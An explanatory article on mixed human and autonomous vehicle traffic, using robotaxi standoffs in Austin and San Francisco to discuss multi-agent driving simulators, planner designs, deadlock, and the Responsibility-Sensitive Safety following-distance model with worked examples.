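# Mixed traffic of human-driven and autonomous vehicles: different driving algorithms in one simulation

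## What is mixed traffic, and why simulate different driving algorithms together?

Mixed traffic, also called mixed autonomy, is road traffic in which people drive some of the vehicles and software drives the others. The simplest version has only human drivers and one make of automated car. On some streets, however, robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) from rival companies now drive alongside each other. Each company's cars run its own decision-making software, and cars from different companies do not coordinate who goes first. Engineers study how such vehicles interact by putting several driving algorithms into one computer simulation, where collisions do no harm and the same encounter can be run again with one thing changed.

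Austin, Texas, has three robotaxi fleets. Alphabet's Waymo has sold rides there since March 2025 and runs about 250 cars over 140 square miles. Amazon's Zoox brought in its box-shaped vehicles in March 2026, and Tesla opened its two-seat Cybercab to the public in early September. These figures, and the claim that Austin is the only city in the world where all three operate, come from 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese technology report that a user reposted on a news portal. More fleets may follow, since the City of Austin's list of operators in November 2025 also included Volkswagen's ADMT and Avride, which were testing, and Hyundai's Motional, which was mapping the streets.

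In October 2026 passers-by filmed one car from each of the three fleets stuck on a narrow street with parked cars along both sides. A white Waymo Jaguar and a Zoox stood nose to nose, with a Cybercab in the same jam. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up several times to make room, without result. The report on 凤凰网 interprets the scene as a decision deadlock, caused by the lack of any way to settle right of way across brands, where human drivers would use eye contact or a wave of the hand. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post that embeds video of the standoff, suggests that cars trained to cope with erratic people are now meeting robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. Either explanation could be right. Neither account includes a statement from the companies, data from the cars, or a description of how the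 standoff ended.

A second case followed on 3 November, this time without a Zoox. Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab, posted a photograph of a Waymo stopped head-on in front of him, and later a street-level picture showing a second Waymo close behind the Cybercab. Alvarez (2026) reported it for a trade site in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*. Dowling says the first Waymo had turned right at the light into the wrong lane, but the photographs show only where the three cars stood, not how long they stayed there or which moved first. If Dowling is right, the trouble began with an ordinary driving error by one car, and any failure to negotiate came afterwards.

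Autonomous cars can block each other even when they come from the same company. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos ended up nose to nose on a narrow dead-end street in San Francisco. Two had apparently touched, and the third drove up and stopped when it detected them, according to Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025). A Waymo employee on the scene had to clear the street, as Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reported.

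Footage also doesn't show whether a stopped car is following its own software or waiting for a person to answer. Waymos request guidance from remote staff when, for instance, they meet a failed traffic light. When a whole section of a city lost power, the requests overwhelmed those staff, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas explained in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026).

### Planners, agents and decentralised control

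The planner is the algorithm that chooses a vehicle's next movements from what the vehicle observes. The car's sensors and map provide estimates of other road users' positions and speeds. The planner predicts where each of them could be over the next few seconds, compares its own car's possible paths against those predictions, picks one, and turns the first stretch of it into steering, throttle and braking. It repeats this process a fraction of a second later with fresh observations. Some designs merge these steps. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) describes "end-to-end" planners, in which one neural network maps sensor data straight to a path.

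Other companies' software makes the prediction step harder. The ego vehicle, the one being tested, has no access to the intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres of other vehicles. According to the survey, it has to act on partial observations and on inferences from motion, context and traffic rules.

An agent is any road user in a simulation whose movement is decided by some procedure, such as a robotaxi, a simulated human driver or a pedestrian. Agents belong to the same agent type if they share a decision algorithm or if a planner can make the same assumptions about them. All cars running one company's software could form a type because they share an algorithm. Cyclists usually form a type because a planner can apply the same assumptions to all of them. It needs these assumptions to anticipate what cyclists might do, and can make them without knowing how any particular cyclist decides.

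Control is decentralised when each agent decides for itself from its own observations, with no common controller. Rahmani and colleagues write this down as a game among $N$ agents. At time $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes every position and speed. Agent $i$ gets only an observation $o_t^i$, a partial view of that state, and its planner $\pi_i$ draws an action from it:

$$a_t^i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_t^i)$$

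The next state then depends on what everyone did. If $\mathbf{a}_t$ stands for the list of all $N$ actions at time $t$, and $P$ for the rules by which the simulated world moves on, then

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

Each car can therefore base its actions only on what it observes, but the outcome depends on the actions of all the cars. In a centralised simulation, by contrast, one learned model takes in the whole scene and computes the next positions of all vehicles together, which keeps their movements consistent with each other. This is useful for producing realistic traffic, but it is a poor test of whether independent drivers can share a street, because the same model controls every vehicle in an encounter.

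Running the two formulas step after step creates a closed loop, in which each decision changes the situation the agents face at the next step. In an open-loop test, a planner produces a path from an initial observation and gets no feedback, and researchers typically compare that path with the one a human driver took. An open-loop test cannot contain a standoff because the planner's actions don't affect the other cars.

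### What the surrounding vehicles do

Even in a closed-loop simulation, the results depend heavily on how the simulator moves road users other than the ego vehicle. For example, the ego vehicle may reach a stretch of road with room for only one car as another car approaches from the far end.

With log replay, the other car follows its recorded path and timing, so it comes through the narrow stretch at the same moment whatever the ego vehicle does. A planner that always waits will look faultless, because the other car always goes and the two never end up in a standoff. If the ego vehicle pulls out instead, the recorded car drives straight into it, although the person driving that day would probably have braked.

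A scripted vehicle follows a fixed path or a simple rule instead of using a full planner. One well-known rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. A car using IDM brakes for whatever is in front of it, but the formula doesn't cover giving way, backing up or taking turns.

A reactive agent chooses its movements in response to other vehicles, including the ego vehicle, and its planner may be as elaborate as the ego vehicle's. It might slow down to leave a narrow stretch free or speed up to enter it first. A study of several driving algorithms needs such agents, but most simulations do not supply them. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the widely used simulators SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically fill the road with simple rule-based traffic or replayed recordings. Learned agents do not necessarily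 solve this problem. Rahmani and colleagues also warn that agents trained to imitate recorded driving may match the recordings well and still fail to respond plausibly once the ego vehicle departs from them. Presumably few recordings show two robotaxis meeting head-on between parked cars.

### Three kinds of difference

Agents can differ in the algorithm itself. One car may follow hand-written rules, another may use a neural network trained on recordings of human driving, and a third may use a neural network that learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. They make decisions differently even when they see the same street, and changing their settings cannot turn one algorithm into another.

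They can also run one algorithm with different settings or goals. Two IDM cars might keep different distances from the car ahead, and two copies of a learned planner might weigh comfort against progress differently. This is an easy way to get variety. In PS-GAIL, one of the training methods in the survey, all agents use the same network and differ only in the agent-specific information that goes into it. According to the survey, even minor changes to reward weights can produce qualitatively different behaviour. But agents that learn together sometimes converge on similar driving, a failure that researchers call diversity collapse, so a hundred nominally different drivers may all drive in nearly the same way.

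Vehicles also differ physically in what they can sense, how hard they can brake, and how much room they take up. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported at the Cybercab's launch that Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, while Waymo and Zoox add radar and a laser-based sensor. Two copies of the same planner could behave differently with those two sets of sensors because they would receive different observations. The Cybercab and the Zoox also have no steering wheel or pedals, so an employee who comes to free a stuck one cannot get in and drive it away.

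The three companies' cars in Austin differ in their software and sensors, and very likely in their settings, so the video cannot show which difference mattered, or whether any did. A simulation can hold the cars and sensors fixed and change only the algorithm. Because vehicles can differ in several ways, it is important to check what "heterogeneous" means when it describes simulated traffic. An experiment that varies only the IDM's settings tests something much narrower than three companies' cars on one street.

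### Two safe cars at one gap

The Austin street can be simplified to two cars arriving from opposite ends of a street where parked cars leave room for only one to pass. Suppose an automated car always waits for a vehicle at the other end to come through before it goes. This rule works with human drivers, because the driver opposite sees the car waiting and drives through, and then the automated car goes. Its maker could test it in human traffic for years without finding a problem.

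If the cars at both ends follow the same rule, it fails at once. Each car sees a vehicle at the far end and waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so both wait again, and this continues for as long as the simulation runs. This circular waiting is called a deadlock. The rule meets the requirement engineers call safety, since no cars collide, but not liveness, which requires every vehicle to eventually reach its destination.

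A bolder rule has its own trouble. Suppose a car creeps forward until the other gives way, which cautious people mostly do. The outcome again depends on who is opposite:

| Rule at one end | At the other end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | A person who takes the invitation | Both get through |
| Wait | Wait | No contact, and neither moves |
| Creep forward | Wait | Both get through, the creeping car first |
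| Creep forward | Creep forward | Nose to nose if both brake in time, a collision if not |

The two automated cars that get through use different rules, while the pairs that fail use identical ones. So a difference between algorithms doesn't necessarily cause failure, and cars can fail even when they share one, which fits what happened to the three Waymos in San Francisco. The outcome depends on whether the two rules are compatible, which neither car's record among people can show. Self-play, which trains a planner against copies of itself, would expose the failures in this table but would not show how the planner handles a car running an unfamiliar algorithm.

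The field's mathematics includes the same dependence. Rahmani and colleagues define an agent's objective as its expected total reward when all the agents' planners act together, so changing one planner can change the score of every other. Whether a planner is safe therefore always depends on the traffic around it. Waymo's own data, which Alvarez cites, show 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. That is a strong safety record, but nearly all the traffic around those cars was human-driven, and the figure does not count time spent standing still. The mix of traffic is also changing fast. In April 2026, Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* (2026) described Tesla's fully driverless cars as a handful. By late October, Alvarez reports, Tesla's Robotaxi service had more than 1,000 vehicles on the Texas register.

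Three questions remain. Can planners that decide independently share a simulated road without colliding and still keep moving? What must each planner be able to predict about the others, given that it has no access to their intentions? How should a simulation handle vehicles that enter or leave while others are in the middle of a manoeuvre? The last question affects the results, because a simulator that deletes any car that has stood still for too long would have shown moving traffic instead of the Austin standoff.

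## How do different driving algorithms run in one simulation?

A simulator can run very different driving algorithms because it requires little from each one. At regular intervals, it gives the algorithm a description of the vehicle's surroundings, and the algorithm returns a movement. This exchange is the same whether the algorithm uses a one-line formula or a large neural network.

### One time step

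Bernhard, Esterle and colleagues (2020), in *BARK*, describe an open-source simulator that follows this pattern closely. Each time step in BARK has four parts:

1. The simulator makes a separate "observed world" for each agent. It contains the map and the other vehicles' positions and speeds, but not the algorithms that drive them. The simulator can also add sensor noise, or leave out vehicles that the agent couldn't see.
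2. Each planner reads its own observed world and returns a trajectory, which is a list of future positions, headings and speeds with a time for each.
3. An execution model works out where each vehicle is on its trajectory when the step ends. It could include steering or braking errors, but BARK's first version has none.
4. The simulator moves all the vehicles at once and advances the clock.

In mathematical terms this is a Markov game. It consists of $N$ agents, a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that turns the state into each agent's observation, and the transition rule $P$. If the agents learn, each also has a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions, however the present state came about. The two formulas for planners and transitions given earlier combine into one:

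$$\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_t}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_t^i\mid o_t^i)$$

The sum covers every combination of actions the agents might choose. The product on the right appears because each agent chooses independently, based on its own observation and without knowing what the others choose in the same step.

Because the cars choose independently, a step can end in a conflict or a stall. Suppose two cars wait at opposite ends of the narrow street, and each goes with probability 1/2. Then both go and conflict with probability 1/4, both wait and stall with probability 1/4, and exactly one goes with probability 1/2.

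In a centralised simulator, one model moves every car, so it can choose their actions jointly instead of independently. It can give probability 1/2 to "left goes, right waits", 1/2 to the reverse, and zero to both going or both waiting. Each car still goes half the time, but they no longer conflict. Rahmani and colleagues describe this pairing of one agent's yielding with another's proceeding as essential for realistic simulation, but it removes the failure that a test of independent cars should detect.

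### Car-following rules

The simplest planners only follow the vehicle ahead. Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published the best-known one, the IDM, in 2000. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$ (the car's own speed minus that of the vehicle ahead):

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\,\big[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\,\big],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

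Here $v_0$ is the desired speed on an empty road, $T$ the desired time gap, $s_0$ the minimum gap in a standing queue, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply the acceleration falls off as the car nears $v_0$, and $s^*$ is the gap the car should have at that moment. On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. In traffic, the car brakes when $s^*$ is too large compared with the actual gap.

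Take a car that follows another at a steady 20 m/s, with a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m and an exponent of 4. The closing speed is zero, so $s^*=2+20\times1.5=32$ m. The acceleration is zero when

$$s=\frac{s^*}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}}}=\frac{32}{\sqrt{1-(20/30)^4}}\approx 35.7\ \text{m}$$

At 32 m the bracket is still slightly negative, so the car drops back a few metres further. With a time gap of 1 s instead, the same formula gives about 24.6 m.

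Suppose the leader suddenly slows to 15 m/s. If $a$ is 1 m/s² and $b$ is 2 m/s², $s^*$ rises to about 67 m and the follower brakes at about 2.8 m/s².

The IDM uses the leader's current speed and does not predict what the leader will do. For roads with several lanes, Bernhard and colleagues combine it with MOBIL, a rule that triggers lane changes to improve traffic flow. Its "politeness factor" accounts for how much a lane change would slow other drivers.

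### Sampling planners

FrenetiX, an open-source planner from the Technical University of Munich, describes positions by their distance along the route and their offset to the side. From the car's present position, it generates many short trajectories that end at different speeds and offsets. It discards those that the car couldn't physically drive, gives the rest penalties for things such as discomfort and delay, and chooses the collision-free trajectory with the lowest total penalty. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes the algorithm as deterministic, so the same input always produces the same trajectory. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) reports that FrenetiX repeats the search at every cycle, even when the old trajectory would still work.

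The planner checks for collisions using a forecast of other road users' movements. FrenetiX can take this forecast from a separate neural network that predicts where each vehicle will be over the next three seconds. The forecast is fixed before the search begins, so it is the same for every candidate trajectory. The planner therefore can't account for an oncoming driver who would give way if the autonomous vehicle pulled out but carry on if it waited.

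When the PDM-Closed planner compares candidate plans, it assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *ForSim*. Their own method updates the forecasts at each imagined step, so that other vehicles can respond to the plan it is testing. They use it to train simulated traffic, and report that the traffic became safer without becoming less efficient or realistic.

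Bi and Wang (2026), in *CommonRoad-Game*, tested an IDM planner and a sampling planner in the same scenario. A person at a keyboard drove a car that cut in ahead of the automated one and stopped. The IDM car braked and stopped behind it. The sampling planner, which assumed that the human's car would keep its speed and heading, changed lanes and came closer to the human's car. This demonstration had only one encounter for each planner, so it doesn't show which is safer, but it does show that the human driver could not have expected both cars to react the same way.

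### Complete driving stacks

Baidu Apollo and Autoware are complete driving stacks, which do everything from processing sensor data to operating the steering. Cavaleri and colleagues explain that perception, planning and control in Apollo are separate components that send each other messages. When Apollo replans, the planning component sends a message that gives the reason and the vehicle, light or sign responsible. Researchers can therefore find out why an Apollo car stopped, which they cannot do from video of a robotaxi.

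The simulator supplies the surroundings, but a stack like this makes its own forecasts of what other road users will do.

### Models that imitate recorded driving

SMART is a neural network that learned to drive from recordings. Such models cut recorded motion into short pieces and assign each typical piece a number, called a token. They learn to predict the next token from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. SMART also represents the road as tokens, and Rahmani and colleagues note that it can run in real time.

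These models make no separate forecast before they act. They learn about other drivers from the recordings, so they should do best among drivers who behave like the people recorded. One badly chosen token can put a car in a position that no recorded driver was in, and errors may then build up.

In the usual arrangement one token model moves every vehicle, and it does so in a fixed order within each time step. For vehicle number $j$ in that order, the model draws the next token $z$ from

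$$p\big(z_{t+1}^{(j)}\mid z_{\le t}^{1:N},\,m,\,z_{t+1}^{(<j)}\big)$$

where $m$ is the map and $z_{\le t}^{1:N}$ the record of everyone's movements so far. The last term contains the moves that the model has already chosen for vehicles earlier in the order. Independent drivers have no such information. The first vehicle has none of it either, so the order creates an arbitrary difference between vehicles that are otherwise alike.

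### The CommonRoad multi-agent platform

CommonRoad is a widely used collection of traffic scenarios in a standard format. Each scenario has a road network, obstacles, and one or more planning problems, which give a car's starting state and the area it has to reach. In the original version, the other vehicles don't react. Engineers in Munich built a multi-agent platform that replaces them with agents, each with its own planning problem and time limit.

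At each 0.1-second step, the platform gathers all the vehicles' states and checks for collisions. One neural network then predicts every vehicle's movements. Each agent receives the states and predicted movements of the vehicles within a set radius and plans its next move. When all the agents have finished, the platform moves all the vehicles at the same time.

The developers used an intersection to show how much the other vehicle matters. A FrenetiX car had to cross while another vehicle approached:

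| What moved the other vehicle | Collision? | Did the FrenetiX car get across? |
|---|---|---|
| A recording | Yes | No |
| A recorded path with adjustable speed | No | No, it stopped to let the other pass and ran out of time |
| A second copy of FrenetiX | No | Yes, it pushed through first while the other slowed and swerved |

Each run tested the same planner, but it failed on safety in the first run and on liveness in the second. Even the third run did not involve two different planners.

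The platform can't run different planners in the same simulation unless researchers change its code. To connect an outside planner, a user writes a short interface for it and enters its name in the simulation settings, according to the package page for *Frenetix Motion Planner*. That setting applies to the whole simulation, so every agent uses the same planner. Researchers can still compare planners by running the scenario again with a different one.

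### Simulators that mix algorithms

BARK can run different planners together because all its models use the same interface. A scenario can contain an IDM car, a car that learned by trial and error, and one that searches through possible sequences of moves. A planner can also use these models to predict what another car will do, so researchers can give it the wrong model and measure how much worse it drives.

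*SMARTS* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator, unrelated to SMART, built around a "Social Agent Zoo", a collection of models that can drive the surrounding vehicles. These agents can be anything from a few lines of script to a full driving stack, and can come from handwritten rules, recorded driving or self-play. In chosen zones of the map, they can take over vehicles from the ordinary background traffic. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents a later platform that also supports different agents, along with sensors and communication between vehicles.

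Some agents in SMARTS may receive the same observations as the car under test, while others read the simulator's internal state directly. Some may also use larger neural networks than a car's computer could run. These advantages help produce competent traffic, but an agent that has them is a poor stand-in for a rival company's car.

Complete stacks are harder to combine. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) connects 12 driving systems to the CARLA simulator through a common interface. However, its tests with several automated vehicles used the same system in every car, and one of them produced a three-car deadlock. *DMAVA* (2026) also runs several complete stacks at once, all of them Autoware.

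Incompatible software is probably one reason. The systems in Drivora need conflicting libraries, and each runs with the version of CARLA it was written for. Two systems that need different versions can't join the same simulation until somebody adapts one of them. SMARTS avoids part of this problem by running each agent as a separate process, on another computer if necessary.

### Time steps and slow planners

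An agent can't react to a change until its next time step. At 20 m/s, a car covers 2 m in a 0.1 s step and 20 m in a 1 s step. In the braking example above, where the follower closes in at 5 m/s, the gap would shrink by 5 m during a 1 s step, before the follower's next decision. BARK's version of the IDM compensates for long steps by assuming that the leader keeps its speed during each step.

The CommonRoad multi-agent platform stops its clock until every planner has finished computing, and each step takes longer to compute than the 0.1 s it represents. This makes experiments repeatable, but it also gives planners unlimited time to compute, while on a real road the other cars would keep moving.

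Bi and Wang couldn't pause their simulation to wait for the planner, because a person was driving one of the cars in real time. Their simulator moves the vehicles every 10 ms, while the planner works in steps of 100 ms, so the simulator requests a new plan every tenth step. The car follows its old plan until the new one arrives. Without careful coordination, the simulation falls behind real time, the car uses the wrong point of its plan, and the planner starts from a state that doesn't match its clock. In their test, the simulation's largest lag was almost 2 seconds without coordination and 0.09 seconds with it.

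### Who decides first

A simulator can let all agents decide before any of them moves, or it can let each agent decide and move in turn. Suppose two identical cars stand at opposite ends of the narrow street, and both follow the rule "go, unless the other car is already moving".

| Step | Both decide at once | Car A decides and moves first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both are at rest, so both start | A starts, B waits |
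| 2 | Both are moving, so both stop | A continues, B waits |
| 3 | Both are at rest, so both start again | A continues, B waits |

When the cars decide simultaneously, they jerk towards each other until they are nose to nose. Both get through when they decide sequentially, because the program happened to list A before B. A researcher who saw only the sequential version would conclude that the rule works.

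Bernhard and colleagues move all vehicles simultaneously so that every planner gets the same information each time a simulation is repeated. They warn that when a simulator passes messages between programs, the timing of those messages can affect the results. This is a problem for simulating complete driving stacks such as Apollo, which communicate this way and resemble commercial robotaxis more closely than the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) does.

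Real cars do not share a clock, so one would usually start slightly earlier. Simulating their decisions simultaneously may therefore produce more perfect ties between identical cars than real traffic would. Repeating such a test with small random delays would show whether the standoff still occurs.

### Perfect perception

The CommonRoad platform gives its agents the true positions of the vehicles around them. This makes it easier to tell a planning error from a perception error, but it also means that any two agents use the same position for a third vehicle. They also predict the same motion for it, because one network makes all the agents' predictions. Cars from two different companies could easily differ in both their position estimates and their predictions.

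Such simplifications can change a test's result. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran FrenetiX in CommonRoad and in BeamNG.tech, a 3D simulator with detailed vehicle physics. They also ran a small version of Autoware in CARLA with simulated laser sensing, and in a basic simulator that supplied the true positions of obstacles. The simpler simulators were 1.8 to 4 times faster, but a scenario could be safe in the simpler simulator and unsafe in the more detailed one, or the reverse.

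The researchers trained a model to predict when two simulators would agree, and used the detailed one only where it seemed necessary. This found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone for the same amount of time. The simulators in each Autoware pair differed in both perception and physics, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Each test also had only one full planner. Such errors might matter more when several planners react to each other's movements, but the study didn't test that.

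### Converting maps, positions and movements

Planners also differ in what they return. The IDM produces an acceleration, FrenetiX produces a trajectory, and Apollo produces steering and throttle commands. SMARTS accepts throttle, brake and steering commands, trajectories, or simple lane-following instructions. BARK requires every planner to return a trajectory.

The simulator must then model how well a vehicle carries out its plan. CommonRoad-Game places the automated car exactly on its planned trajectory, while the human's car has limited engine power and tyre grip and responds with a delay, so any comparison between the two drivers would favour the automated one.

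Maps and coordinates also need converting. CommonRoad planners usually measure position along a route, while the simulator uses ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates. The planners also use different points on the car to define its position. In CommonRoad-Game, the sampling planner uses the rear axle and the IDM planner uses the centre of the car. If the axles are 2.8 m apart, these points are about 1.4 m apart. Confusing them would misplace the car by most of the 2 m minimum gap in the IDM example, and a resulting collision would look like a planning error.

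## What must each vehicle be able to assume about the others?

Most of the planners described so far rely on forecasts of what other road users will do. A forecast can be good enough for choosing a comfortable path and still occasionally be wrong in a way that leads to a collision. To rule out collisions, a planner needs to assume limits that other vehicles will not exceed, such as a maximum braking rate for the car ahead.

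Those limits are hard to choose. Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars close on every side. If they steer into it, it cannot avoid a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this case to show that no car can guarantee it will never be in a collision, since a car that avoided every such position would have to stay off the road. A driver must therefore assume some good behaviour from others to drive at all, but assuming too much will eventually lead to a collision.

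All three worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, and they based their solution to the dilemma on a legal principle, the duty of care. It requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers meet this duty by preparing for a reasonable worst case and ignoring anything more extreme. With Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the three tried to define that worst case mathematically.

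They wanted a proof partly because test driving cannot show that an automated car is safe enough. Human driving leads to about one fatal accident per million hours. They calculate that a maker would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its car is a thousand times safer, and repeat those miles after any change to the planning software. On a road with several fleets, a change to a rival's software might also require repeating them.

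### The RSS rules and the safe following distance

RSS starts from five rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Let others give you the right of way, and never take it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Software needs a mathematical version of each rule. For the rule about the car in front, it is a minimum gap:

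$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe gap between the rear car's front bumper and the front car's rear bumper.
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the present speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the response time, the longest the rear car might take to start braking.
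- $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the strongest acceleration the rear car might apply during the response time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the braking that the rear car will apply at the least once it has responded.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking that the front car might apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

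RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than $a_{\text{acc}}$. Then it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still unsafe, it must stay there. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that pairing the safe gap with this response is useful because it reduces a question about the future to a condition the car can check from present positions and speeds.

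### Why no one crashes if everyone complies

The proof for a single lane needs six premises:

1. Both cars drive forwards, and neither reverses or rolls back.
2. The front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$.
3. The gap is safe when the rear car first sets off.
4. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car starts braking within the response time and accelerates at no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$ until then.
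5. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped, and it does not set off again while the gap is unsafe.
6. $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$.

It also takes working brakes, sensors and software for granted, because RSS covers only a car's decisions.

Suppose the gap has just shrunk to $d_{\min}$. In the worst case that the premises allow, the front car immediately brakes at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates for its whole response time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. Because the rear car slows down less quickly, if their speeds are ever equal, the rear car is faster from then until it stops, and the gap only shrinks. The gap must therefore be smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The cars are apart at the start, and they are still apart at the end because the formula makes the starting gap cover the difference between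 their stopping distances.

This argument covers one emergency, and induction extends it to the whole drive. The cars cannot touch while the gap is safe. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, the prescribed response prevents contact until the rear car has either restored a safe gap or stopped. If it has stopped, it sets off again only once the gap is safe, so the same argument applies to the next emergency.

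If every car in a line behaves this way towards the car ahead, nobody gets hit from behind. Each car can work out its limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest, so it never has to analyse the whole traffic scene. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the result to lane changes, pedestrians and hidden areas.

None of the RSS premises concerns how the other car makes its decisions, so the rules treat a car using the IDM, a car using a sampling planner and a human-driven car alike if they stay within the bounds. This is the most useful property of RSS on a road with several companies' software, because a company has to know its rivals' limits but not their algorithms. Hasuo compares the rules to contracts: each vehicle relies on the others to stay within certain bounds, and must stay within the bounds they rely on. For example, a car braking to avoid the vehicle ahead mustn't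 brake harder than the vehicle behind is prepared for.

Hasuo calls the premise that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$ crucial, but it is easy to overlook. An automated car following a heavy truck may not meet it, because the car may be able to brake harder than the truck. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s. The car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² until then, and can guarantee braking of 9 m/s², while the truck can brake at no more than 6 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of 1.4 m, but the vehicles would need about 3.7 m. They come closest while both are still moving, and the formula compares only their starting and stopping positions.

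### A worked example

Take two cars at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. Then

$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+\frac{21^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}\approx 40.4\ \text{m}$$

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different gaps:

| Assumption | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
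| As above | 40.4 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| The front car could stop dead | 65.4 m |
| The rear driver needs 1.5 s to respond | 73.4 m |
| The rear vehicle can guarantee only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |

The IDM car in the earlier example settles 35.7 m behind its leader at this speed. That is almost 5 m less than the RSS safe distance, even though the car follows its own formula exactly. If the leader braked at 8 m/s² and the IDM car gave the worst response RSS allows, which includes braking at only 4 m/s², it would hit the leader at about 6 m/s. The IDM car would probably respond better than that, because its formula has no upper limit on braking, and braking at 4.4 m/s² would be enough to stop in time.

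Whether the car complies with RSS also depends on the response time. Hasuo gives sample values that match this example except for a response time of 0.3 s. With those values, the safe gap falls to 34.1 m and the same IDM car complies. A researcher who counts RSS violations in a simulation could therefore pass or fail identical driving by changing only the response time.

Cars from different companies can crash if the companies disagree on these numbers. Suppose one fleet assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s², and its car follows at 32.0 m. The car ahead belongs to another fleet and brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency. In the worst case, the follower hits it at about 8 m/s, even though each company may have a correct proof for its own settings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, which amount to a list of what drivers may assume about each other.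 The values could still differ between human drivers and automated cars, or between dry roads and ice.

### Cars that meet head-on

When two cars approach each other in one lane, RSS requires a gap long enough for both to stop. The car on the wrong side must brake harder than the one travelling in the correct direction. If both drive at 5 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², with the response time and acceleration from the example above, the safe gap is 14.5 m.

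On a narrow street, this rule stops both cars before they touch but does not get them moving again. In *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) object that the planning method in the original RSS paper leaves open who goes first when paths cross. They warn that ignoring the other driver's intentions at a narrowing can easily cause a deadlock.

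One proposal is for the car to use two sets of assumptions at once. Its main planner works on the assumption that others will cooperate, and keeps checking whether they do. A second planner runs in parallel and ensures that the car can still avoid causing a collision if they don't. Only the emergency plan then has to rely on the assumed bounds on others' behavior, so everyday driving can be less timid. Designing rules that also ensure progress is a separate problem.

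### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

RSS does not specify how to choose a number like 8 m/s². Standard 2846, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, gives a procedure in which designers prepare for the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of others. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) quotes a definition of reasonably foreseeable behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

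Designers first describe a simple situation, such as following another vehicle, then identify the movements that could bring the other road user closer to the ego vehicle, and finally set a bound on each movement. For a vehicle ahead, they need only its hardest braking. For one behind, they need its strongest acceleration and its weakest braking. For one alongside, they need its sideways speed and acceleration, its changes of heading, and how far it wanders within its lane. For a pedestrian crossing the road, they need bounds on almost everything. Reaction time also belongs on the list, which then includes all four constants of the RSS formula.

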